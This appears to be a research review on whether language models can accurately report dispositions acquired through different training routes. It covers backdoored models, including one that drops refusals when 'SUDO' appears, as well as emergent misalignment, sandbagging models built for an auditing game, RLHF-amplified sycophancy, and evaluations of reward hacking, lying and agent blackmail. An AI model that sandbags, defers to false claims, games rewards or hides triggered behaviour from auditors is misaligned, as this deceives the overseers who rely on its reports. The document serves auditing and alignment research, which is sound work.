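# Testing language model self-reports on dispositions acquired through indirect training

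## Self-reports, instilled dispositions and native ones

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Nobody can yet tell from the weights how a model will act in a new situation, so developers mostly run it through many test situations and record what it does. Asking the model would take far less work. It will readily answer whether it flatters its users, or whether it would cheat on a coding task that it could not solve honestly. These answers are useful only if they are true, and to learn how often they are, researchers need models whose tendencies they already know.

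A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as taking gambles over sure gains, or dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back. A self-report is the model's answer, in words or on a scale, to a question about its own dispositions. Neither definition depends on whether the model is conscious. If a model calls itself cautious and chooses cautiously, the report is accurate.

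A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known disposition so that they can test methods on it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice in place of organisms that are harder to study. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research proposal from Anthropic, argued for building such models as "in vitro" demonstrations of dangerous failures. The disposition that researchers train into a model organism is called installed, whereas a native disposition is one that a model has from its ordinary training.

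### How training changes a model

Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning, or further training, a finished chat model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply prompts with the responses they want, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. If every response shows the same habit, the model usually picks it up. The method is called transcript training when the examples are conversations in which the assistant behaves in the chosen way.

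Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. A layer that multiplied its input x by a weight matrix W now computes (W + (α/r)BA)x, where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the dimension they share (the rank) and α is a scaling constant. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, a rank-1 adapter has 8,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million.

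In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example answers. A scoring rule gives each response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. The model can therefore acquire a disposition that nobody demonstrated or, in some cases, intended.

Preference training uses judgments about written responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. *KTO* (2024) notes that such labels are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons.

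### Models that could describe what they had learned

Much of the research on self-reports starts from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI. They fine-tuned large models such as GPT-4o on examples of risky decisions. In one example, reported in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the choice was a 50% chance of winning $100 over a guaranteed $50. Both options are worth $50 on average, so the choice reflects only a taste for risk. The data contained no words like "risk" and no examples of the model describing itself. When the researchers then asked the model about itself, without any training examples in the prompt, it described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

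The team then fine-tuned a model on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that had security holes, again without any label. When asked to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100, the model gave it a 15. It rated its own alignment (roughly, how well its values match what people want) at 40, although nothing in the data concerned its values. Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that this low score made the team look further. They found what is now called emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In at least this case, a model's self-report pointed to a disposition its makers did not know about.

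Other groups have since repeated parts of this work on open models. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original settings with rank-1 adapters in a single layer and measured the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behavior. The share was 1.00 for risky choices and 0.85 for insecure code. For Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get its partner to utter a secret word without using it itself, the share was 0.66 when the word was "ring" and 0.56 when it was "spring". All of these dispositions came from supervised examples, so the directness of the training cannot explain the spread. A strategy in a word game is probably harder to describe than a taste for gambles, and the experiments also used three different models. Comparisons between kinds of training have to control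 for such differences.

"Risky" is also a coarse answer, which a model could give by luck. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested much more detailed self-reports. The researchers invented 100 agents, each making a different kind of purchase, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and square footage, and each agent weighed them by five random numbers between −100 and +100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per agent without showing them the numbers. They then used fresh choices to check which weights each model had learned, before asking it how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at r = .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations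 were .10 and −.01, which rules out common sense as the explanation.

How the model produces these self-reports is less clear. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the Betley result to require privileged access by the model to its own internals. Plunkett and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the training that instilled risk-taking may also have instilled, as a by-product, the habit of describing oneself as a risk-taker. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for a simple mechanism of this sort. It reproduced the risky-choice result on the open model Gemma 3 12B and found that the adapter mostly adds one constant vector to the network's internal activity, which pushes the model toward a general concept. A model pushed toward "risk" will choose the gamble and will also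 describe itself as risk-taking when asked. The self-report would still be true, but because the same push affected both the model's choices and its words. A disposition acquired in another way, or one that is not a single broad concept, may not be accompanied by a matching self-description.

Self-reports can fail when a model has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Betley and colleagues found that their models generally could not name the trigger. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns that a trigger leads to misbehavior does not thereby learn to get from the misbehavior back to the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested this on two small models, one of which stopped refusing harmful requests when the word "SUDO" appeared in its input. They asked each model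 to guess its trigger and scored how much the guess overlapped with the real one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score was 0 even for the best of many guesses.

Betley and colleagues addressed this with reversal training, which adds flipped copies of the training examples so that the model also learns to go from response to prompt. Shen and colleagues report that it worked on large models such as GPT-4o. On the two small ones, it raised the score only to 0.02 and 0.042, with 200 guesses allowed. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for proposing triggers that actually made it misbehave, did help. Wang, Engels and colleagues set an easier task, reporting whether a backdoor exists at all, and their models failed that too. Those models followed the backdoor almost perfectly on new examples of the trained kind, but were worse at reporting it than the original model.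 A model can therefore fail to report a disposition even when the most direct kind of training has firmly instilled it.

### Quirks, native tendencies and the ground between

When researchers install a quirk with examples they wrote, they know the right answer before they ask the model about it. But ordinary training produces few dispositions by drilling one habit and little else. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that tests on model organisms implicitly assume the organisms resemble deployed models, and that narrow training can destroy this resemblance. They examined 80 published organisms that each followed a hidden decision rule. General chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their measure of how natural the written reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%. One organism, which had learned to answer with only "yes" or "no",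 gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. A model in that state fails a self-report test regardless of what it could otherwise have reported. Tests on organisms could also overestimate how well deployed models can report their dispositions, since a habit that fills the whole training set may be easier to report than one that a model picked up among thousands of others.

The real target is native dispositions, which are hard to grade. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) divided each of nine behavioral evaluations into conditions, measured how models behaved in each, and asked the models to predict their own rates. In the test of sycophancy (caving in to the user), the conditions were exam subjects, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer under pushback. Across twelve model set-ups from six labs, predictions based on a plain description of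 the situation barely correlated with behavior (+0.04). The correlation rose to +0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions.

Even the +0.24 need not reflect self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question, with the same test items, about "capable AI agents in general", and the answers predicted the model's behavior just as well (+0.28). To see how much a model could know about itself in particular, they also estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model. It was only about 4% on the test of plain ability, where models tend to find the same subjects hard, but as high as 97% on tests of whether an agent keeps to a company's policies. An experimenter who instills a quirk can choose one that nobody could guess from general knowledge of AI assistants. Native tendencies aren't chosen this way, so an accurate report of one may just be a good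 guess about chatbots in general.

Studies that use personality-style questionnaires find a similar gap. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters rarely agreed with nine well-known models' descriptions of themselves, except about wordiness. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) even found that, for some traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behavior.

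Comparing these results with Betley's can't establish whether self-reports get worse as training gets more natural, because the two groups of studies differ in nearly everything else, including the models, the questions, the scoring and the breadth of the disposition. Plunkett and colleagues kept the question format fixed and found that models reported native preferences only a little less accurately than installed ones. For 100 new agents whose preferences nobody had trained in, the models' reports correlated with the weights they natively used at .46 and .40. After the models had practiced reporting the installed weights, those correlations rose to .71 and .70. This is the best evidence so far that practice on artificial cases can carry over to native ones. However, these native preferences were the models' ideas of what a character would like, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose,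 so common sense could help the models report them. It could not help with the installed preferences, because their weights were random.

Other attempts to train the skill generalized less well. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether a number they would give was even or odd. GPT-4o's accuracy on unseen datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and the models predicted themselves better than other models with the same training could. The gain did not extend to more complex tasks. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior and found only narrow improvement. The training also changed that behavior, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

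A disposition of intermediate realism can be more useful than either a quirk or a native tendency. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes four grades of realism. In the lowest, a model shows a behavior because someone explicitly trained or prompted it to. In the second, the behavior arises in a set-up chosen to make it likely. In the third, it arises under normal training, and in the highest, it arises even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. Quirks belong in the lowest grade and native dispositions in the top two. Experimenters cause an intermediate disposition and can verify it, but they use methods closer to ordinary training than supervised examples of a quirk. They might fine-tune a model on generated articles that describe or imply the disposition, use a reward to bring it out, or produce it as a side effect of training on something narrower. They can still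 compare the result with the untrained model. They lose some certainty because they have to measure what the training produced and can no longer determine it from their data alone. Evans, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), put realistic model organisms among the most valuable things researchers could build.

Early evidence suggests that how a model acquires a disposition affects how accurately it reports it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), models that learned a restriction from reward alone obeyed it as often as models that learned it from examples, but reported it even less. The central question is whether self-reports generally become less accurate as the path to a disposition becomes less direct.

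A second question, which matters more for using self-reports in practice, is whether success on quirks predicts success on other kinds of disposition. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the untrained ability unreliable and train a single adapter, across hundreds of model organisms, to make each one state its disposition. Auditors would want to use such a tool on dispositions that nobody installed. The transfer gap is the fall in the tool's accuracy between the kind of disposition it was trained on and dispositions acquired by another route. The two questions can have different answers, because untrained models might report every kind of disposition about equally badly while a trained reporter does very well on quirks and much worse on everything else.

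## Choosing which training routes to compare

Before testing whether self-reports get worse as training becomes less direct, an experimenter has to decide what "less direct" means. The phrase covers at least four differences between acquisition routes, the kinds of training through which a model can acquire a disposition. Routes can differ in whether the training text describes the disposition in words, and in whether it demonstrates the disposition by showing an assistant that behaves that way. They can also differ in whether there is any text to learn from or only a reward that favors the disposition, and in whether the experimenters intended the model to acquire it.

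| Acquisition route | Does the training text describe the disposition? | Does the text demonstrate it? | Does only a reward favor it? | Did anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript training | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Synthetic documents | Yes, or it states facts that imply it | No | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Side effect of narrow fine-tuning | No | No, it demonstrates something else | No | No |

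The four routes can't be ranked by a single measure of directness. Synthetic documents are further from the behavior than transcripts are, because they never show the assistant at work, but they are closer to the self-report, because they contain sentences that the model could simply repeat. *Tell, don't show*, an early comparison from 2023, gave models descriptions and demonstrations that implied different behavior, and the descriptions influenced the models' behavior less. But in *AuditBench*, a collection of models with hidden behaviors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents confess more readily than models trained on transcripts.

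Most pairs of routes also differ in two or more columns, so a gap between their results has several possible causes. Experimenters can narrow these down with a hybrid route. For example, if they add a few descriptive documents to a set of transcripts, the hybrid differs from plain transcript training only in the first column.

### One disposition by four routes

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an AuditBench model that agrees with users despite their mistakes, even serious ones. For example, if a user insisted that 17 × 6 is 112, the model would agree even though it can work out the correct answer, 102.

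For transcript training, the experimenters would write conversations in which the user makes such a claim and the assistant apologizes and accepts it. They would not describe the assistant as deferential in any of the conversations, and they should cover many subjects, such as arithmetic, history and medication doses, so that the conversations have only the deference in common.

Synthetic documents would describe the assistant's deference to users without including conversations that show it. One might be a fictional evaluation report in which the assistant accepted a bookkeeper's wrong total in most trials, and another a news article about customers who noticed the same behavior. A less direct set might include only the fact that the assistant's developers graded it by how often users felt they had been right, so the model would have to infer the deference.

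In reinforcement learning, the simplest way to train deference deliberately is to give one point when the model endorses a false claim and none when it corrects the user. A reward can also produce deference unintentionally. Developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more deferential. They consider training that maximizes reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response y a probability proportional to p(y) × exp(β r(y)), where p(y) is the response's probability before training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. Agreement with false claims increases exactly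 when exp(β r) is higher on average among the agreeing responses than among the correcting ones.

Suppose, for example, that the original model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the weight of each agreeing response by about 2.7, which raises the agreement rate to about 40%. If the model had started at 1%, the same reward would have raised the rate to less than 3%. A reward of this kind therefore amplifies existing deference but has little effect on a model that almost never defers. This makes it harder to distinguish a disposition installed by training from one the model already had. Experimenters who use this route should put the same self-report questions to the original model, because it may already have some deference to report.

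Ordinary preference data may not instill the disposition being studied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets and found that the preferred ones were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data might teach a model to agree with users who are right, which is a different disposition.

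Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) give a real example of the side-effect route in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote every assistant reply in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping its content the same, then fine-tuned five models on the result. When users voiced a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. As a control, they rewrote the same conversations in a cold style and fine-tuned two of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so the warmth caused the extra errors, not fine-tuning in general.

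The 11 points overstate the deference, because the warm models' error rate was also about 7 points higher on plain questions, which contained no user belief to defer to. Only the remaining 4 points or so come from going along with the user. An experimenter using these models would have to score the difference between the two conditions and check the rewritten replies for softened corrections. If the rewriting turned "that's wrong" into "I can see why you'd think that", the data contain mild demonstrations of deference, and the table's last row no longer describes them.

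The four models would also end up with slightly different dispositions. The warm models' extra errors were most frequent when the user sounded sad, and nothing in the transcripts or the simple reward would produce that pattern. The report "I tend to agree with users even when they're wrong" could be correct for all four models, but adding "especially when they're upset" would make it correct only for the warm one.

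### How fine-tuning could produce a self-report

The best-developed account of how models come to report dispositions is the constant-vector explanation by Wang, Engels and colleagues, who tested it in several steps. It is much more modest than the idea that models have a general ability to observe themselves, which would give little reason to expect the training route to matter.

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which an adapter changes. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens. Half of the tokens came from a training example about choosing between gambles, and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then compared the directions of each pair of vectors. Almost all of the vectors lay along the same line, so the adapter was making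 much the same change whether or not the text called for a decision.

Next they tested whether this change was enough by itself by extracting the shared direction and adding it to the original model as a fixed vector, without the adapter. In a task where the model had to learn an unnamed numerical function and then describe it, the fixed vector matched the adapter in the early layers, though less consistently. They also trained vectors from scratch, and these did as well as the adapters or better, except on the backdoor task. For a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with the extracted vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Russian.

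Their explanation, which they call a fuzzy hypothesis, is that the original model already represents the concept of caution and uses it for many purposes. Fine-tuning would then strengthen that representation, which changes both the model's choices and its self-description.

The adapter results of Bozoukov and colleagues fit this well. An adapter adds the term (α/r)BAx. When the rank r is 1, Ax is a single number and B is a single column, so the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed direction. Much larger adapters, with rank 32 on every layer, produced no better reports for risky choices or insecure code. They improved reports only in the word game, where the share of correct answers rose by 6 percentage points for one secret word and 12 for the other. The word game involves a strategy, which may be harder to represent with one direction than a taste for risk is.

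Bozoukov and colleagues also replaced the adapters with fixed vectors, which worked about as well. They then checked whether the vectors for risky choices and insecure code had anything in common, such as a general tendency to introspect. The two sets of vectors were close to perpendicular, and adding a vector from one setting produced few correct reports in the other (at most 0.22). The model seems to learn to describe each disposition as it acquires it, without gaining a general ability to describe itself.

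One limit of this account is that a constant vector need not stand for anything the model could put into words. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train single vectors that improved models at mathematics. In one model, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training, mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit. A model changed in this way has a new disposition, but the vector contains no concept like "careful reasoner" for the model to report.

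The constant vector may also result partly from how researchers build model organisms. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined how fine-tuning changed the activations of 33 model organisms on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI investigator that saw these changes and could give the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An investigator that could only chat with the models, using fifty prompts, did so in 39%. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, in which a model easily improves its predictions by always representing a concept that every training example shares. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the investigators could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The broad fine-tuning used to produce chat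 models left little or no trace.

If models' self-reports depend on such a trace, then the share of training data that concerns a disposition should affect those reports at least as much as the training route does. A model trained only on transcripts about deference and a model trained on such transcripts mixed with ordinary conversation might be equally deferential but give very different self-reports.

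### Why a narrow trigger should defeat the report

Now suppose the model defers only to users who mention that they are doctors, and a user who hasn't mentioned this asks, "Do you go along with users who are wrong?" If the concept of deference becomes active only after the model reads that the user is a doctor, it won't be active here to tilt the answer toward "yes". The model will say what it would have said before the training, most likely that it politely corrects mistakes.

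A backdoor experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that even a constant vector doesn't get around this problem. They trained a model to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe when it didn't. Adding the same vector at the last token every time was enough to teach this almost perfectly. Their tentative explanation is based on attention, the mechanism by which one token position collects information from earlier ones. The vector may change the last position's query, which determines what information it collects, so that it picks up the trigger if there is one and this pushes the model toward risk. Restoring the original query stopped the backdoor from working, which supports this explanation. So fine-tuning can change a model permanently while the concept the model would need for its report is still absent most of the time.

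This experiment doesn't show that vectors caused the failed reports, because ordinary adapters failed in the same way. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) provide better evidence in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They argue that a model asked a general question about itself falls back on stock claims, such as being helpful and harmless. To fix this, they trained an extra adapter to keep the direction associated with the hidden behavior active while the model answers. Once one of their models had learned to reply reliably in French after a rare trigger, it gave at least one correct report in five attempts for more than half of the general questions. When they used a random direction instead, the correct reports disappeared.

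Their method needs the model's fine-tuning data to find the right direction, but it does not seem to give the model the answer. When they applied it to earlier versions of the same model, which had seen some of the data but had not yet learned the behavior well, those versions reported correctly on at most 8% of the questions. This supports the idea that models fail to report triggered dispositions because the relevant concept is inactive, not because they have no trace of them.

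Every disposition depends on some condition, and even plain deference shows only when a user is wrong. These conditions can be broad or narrow, and training data can narrow them by accident. Experimenters often add ordinary conversations to keep a model normal in other respects, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for half of their transcripts, but this also teaches the model when not to show the disposition. A fair comparison should keep the condition equally broad on every route. Otherwise, a route could seem to produce bad reports only because its data taught a narrower disposition.

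### What each account predicts

A model could arrive at a correct self-report in at least three ways, and which training route should do best depends on which of these the model uses.

Models might report their dispositions by recalling descriptions of them. If so, training on synthetic documents should produce much better self-reports than the other three routes, which should do little better than no training at all because they provide no description to recall. Models might even report dispositions they don't act on. For example, a model trained on many articles about its deference might say it is deferential while still correcting its users. In AuditBench, document-trained models confessed more readily, which fits this account. But recall can't explain every self-report, because the models of Plunkett and colleagues reported preferences that no text had described. A few descriptions may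 also not be enough. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, adding 20 questions and answers that named every banned ingredient to the supervised examples did not restore the model's ability to list them. These made up only about 2% of the data, and the model was fairly small, so adding more might have worked.

If models instead detect a broad shift in their own activations, the route that moves the activations furthest toward a concept the model can name should have the advantage. Transcripts and documents should both do well as long as their data are concentrated. Reinforcement learning should do worse because it seems to change models less. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 on a measure of similarity to the original model's internal representations, where 1 means no change. Supervised models that performed comparably on the new task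 had moved much further away. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning creates many internal features that the original model lacks, while reinforcement learning creates few.

Side effects are harder to fit into this account, because the shift might be toward the wrong concept. The warm models would probably call themselves warm, which would be true but would leave out their deference. Results on emergent misalignment suggest that whether a model's self-description includes the side effect depends on the training data. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice both behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. It also suggests that training on insecure code may strengthen the harmful behavior without much changing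 how the model describes itself.

The ranking of routes is also less secure than these studies suggest. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train models to show the same quirk about equally often. They found that no simple ranking of the methods held across quirks, models and tools for reading activations. A model reading its own activations might be just as inconsistent.

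At worst, models may infer their answers from general knowledge of AI assistants, in which case the training route should make no difference. In one example from Blandfort and Pawar, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give up a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time, and it predicted the same for a capable AI assistant in general. If fine-tuning didn't change that belief, all four deferential models would deny being deferential. A newer model might have learned that chatbots tend to flatter their users, and then all four versions of it would correctly report being deferential, but only by luck.

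To detect this, the experimenters would use each route a second time to train a contrarian model, which disputes what users say even when the users are right. If the deferential and contrarian models describe themselves the same way, neither is reporting what it learned. The contrarian model also guards against a problem specific to this example, that a deferential model may agree with whatever the question implies. It will say yes to "You tend to give in to users, don't you?" and may also say yes to "You stand your ground, don't you?" The experimenters therefore have to ask neutral questions or ask both versions.

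Good reports from document-trained models would fit both recall and a readable shift, so they wouldn't distinguish the two. Good reports from transcript-trained models would be evidence against recall, especially if the reports got worse when the experimenters diluted the data without making the model less deferential. If models trained on transcripts and models trained by reinforcement learning were equally deferential under equally broad conditions, a difference in how well they reported it would fit a readable shift but not general knowledge. This comparison would need a carefully chosen reward. The reward in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* penalized the names of banned ingredients wherever they appeared, so the model may have failed to list them because it had learned not to write the words.

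If a study includes a side effect of narrow fine-tuning, it makes sense to train that model first. Experimenters can choose what to put into transcripts, documents and rewards, but they have to discover what narrow fine-tuning has done to a model. Once they have measured how strongly and in which situations the side effect appears, they can train the other three models to match it.

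## Scoring a self-report and ruling out guesswork

Once the four models are equally deferential, the experimenters ask each one about itself and turn its answers into numbers. Suppose they put n general questions to a model, such as "Do you behave unusually in certain situations?", and sample k answers to each. The report rate is the share of all answers that correctly state the disposition:

report rate = (number of correct answers) / (n × k)

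The prompt-level hit rate is the share of questions that get at least one correct answer:

hit rate = (number of questions with at least one correct answer) / n

Kutsyk and Zieliński ask 100 questions five times each and rely mainly on the hit rate, the share of questions that get at least one correct answer, because an auditor needs only one good lead. This gives much higher scores than the share of all answers that are correct. If each of k answers is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the expected hit rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 20% chance per answer, all five answers are wrong 0.8^5 = 33% of the time, so the expected hit rate is 67%. Two papers could therefore report 20% and 67% for the same model because they used different measures.

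A model's answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, which makes the hit rate a little lower than it would be if the answers were independent. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models had learned to bring up German nationalism. With an introspection adapter attached, it reported this in 9% of its answers. Its hit rate was 33%, compared with the 38% expected from independent answers.

Neither score counts the damage done by wrong answers. For that, experimenters need the hallucination rate:

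hallucination rate = (number of answers describing a distinctive disposition the model lacks) / (n × k)

If a model gives one correct answer and four invented ones to every question, its hit rate is 100% and its hallucination rate is 80%. An auditor who didn't already know the truth would have little basis for picking the correct one.

Among wrong answers, Kutsyk and Zieliński distinguish hallucinations from answers that name only part of the behavior, stock claims that any chatbot would make, answers that perform the behavior instead of describing it, and incoherent text. Across their eight test models, 59% of answers were hallucinations with the introspection adapter and 29% with their own adapter, which they train separately for each model. They don't check whether an answer gives the right trigger, though, so an answer that names the right behavior still counts as correct if it says the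 behavior happens "when the user greets me in Spanish" and the real trigger is something else.

### Who decides what is correct

Each model gives 500 answers, so the experimenters usually have another language model, called the judge, grade them. Shenoy and colleagues tell their judge to accept any answer that describes the right category of behavior. For example, if a model gives overlong answers, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct, even though it doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. Kutsyk and Zieliński use nearly the same instructions.

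The self-report "I handle disagreement with users badly" might be scored as correct for both a deferential model and the contrarian control, so the instructions need to require self-reports to state the direction of the behavior, deferential or contrarian.

Long, vague answers can also score well. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested split personality training, in which a second, "honest" persona reviews what the model has just written. On the model that switches to French, the method got hits on 44 of 100 questions, but many of the reviews they inspected said only that the model had hidden behavioral patterns. When they also required a hit to include the word "French" or "France", the method's hits fell from 44 to 0, while those of their own adapter fell from 90 to 85.

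They also had four people and two AI models regrade samples of the judge's decisions. The human majority agreed with only 64% of the answers the judge had accepted. The judge found 80% of the answers the humans accepted, so overall it accepted about 25% more than they did. With a sample like this, experimenters can correct the report rate:

corrected rate = j × a + (1 − j) × b

Here j is the share of answers the judge accepted, a is the share of those that the raters also accept, and b is the share of the judge's rejections that the raters would have accepted. When j is small, the corrected rate depends mostly on b. For the German nationalism model with Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter, the correction raised the report rate from 3% to 40%, because the raters accepted many of the answers the judge had rejected. The 40% is very uncertain because it rests on only about seven answers per verdict,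 but the correction still shows why people should reread rejected answers as well as accepted ones.

### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

A report can also be scored as correct just because the reporter makes the same claim about many models. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter tends to hallucinate dispositions from its own training set. They encountered this problem when they tested it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained for an auditing game. Both models sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on tests, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably.

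With the adapter attached, 33.0% of the two sandbagging models' answers were self-reports of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that don't sandbag. The adapter therefore seems to detect the behavior to some extent, but nearly half of the 33.0% would have appeared even if the models didn't sandbag.

A hit rate would raise both the raw result and the baseline. If the answers were independent, five attempts per question would raise the result from 33.0% to 86% and the baseline from 15.8% to 58%. Someone who saw only the 86% might think the method had nearly solved the problem.

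The baseline also affects what an auditor should conclude from a single answer. Suppose one in ten models under audit sandbags. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 would come from sandbaggers, and about 33 of those would claim sandbagging. About 142 of the 900 answers from other models would also claim it, so only 19% of the claims would come from sandbaggers.

Even the difference between 33.0% and 15.8% is hard to interpret. The adapter had trained on models that fail a certain kind of question unless the user gives a password, and most of its answers about the two new models described this same behavior. Those descriptions were wrong, since one model sandbagged generally and the other only on hacking challenges, but Shenoy and colleagues counted any claim of deliberate underperformance as a success. They warn that the adapter may have reacted to some unrelated feature that the two models shared with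 the models in its training set. They also had no harmless models for comparison, since every baseline model had some other bad behavior.

Experimenters need a second baseline, the trained model's score without a reporter. Kutsyk and Zieliński included a model fine-tuned only on ordinary, human-written answers, and counted a report as correct if it mentioned unusually thorough answers. Without their reporter, an adapter, the model's reports were already correct 55% of the time, probably because many chatbots would describe themselves this way. The adapter raised this to 72%, so it accounts for only 17 percentage points of the score.

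### When the answer is a number

Some questions ask how often a model does something, or in which situations. The usual score is the correlation between reported and measured behavior across conditions. If ŷᵢ is the rate the model reports in condition i, yᵢ is the rate the experimenters measure, and ŷ̄ and ȳ are the averages of each, then

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − ŷ̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − ŷ̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Suppose a model gives in to users 50% of the time on arithmetic, 60% on history and 70% on medicine, but reports 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is 1 because the reported rates rise by the same amounts as the actual rates, but the model understates its deference by 40 percentage points in every subject. To catch this, experimenters also need the signed bias, which is the average of ŷᵢ − yᵢ.

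If the model correctly says "about 60%" for every subject, its bias is zero but the correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar score such constant answers as 0. Correlation therefore suits questions about when a disposition appears, while a report rate is better for finding out whether the model knows it has the disposition at all.

Measurement noise also limits the correlation. A rate measured on 20 questions can easily be off by 10 points, so even perfect self-knowledge would not give a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation and drop the cases where noise outweighs the signal.

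### What "Strangers to Themselves" found

Seven of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations cover demographic bias, knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking (here, picking a wrong answer because it earns more points), lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and blackmail or similar acts by an AI agent. The other two come from a simulated airline help desk and measure how often the agent breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human. Six of the twelve model entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

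| Source of the prediction | Information given | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured record | +0.19 |
| A separate analyst model | The same record | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
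| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior (averaged) | None needed | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The +0.35 slightly exaggerates this because averaging several models' answers removes some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against its own behavior and then against other models' behavior. The correlations were +0.27 and +0.25, so the answers were barely more accurate about the model that gave them.

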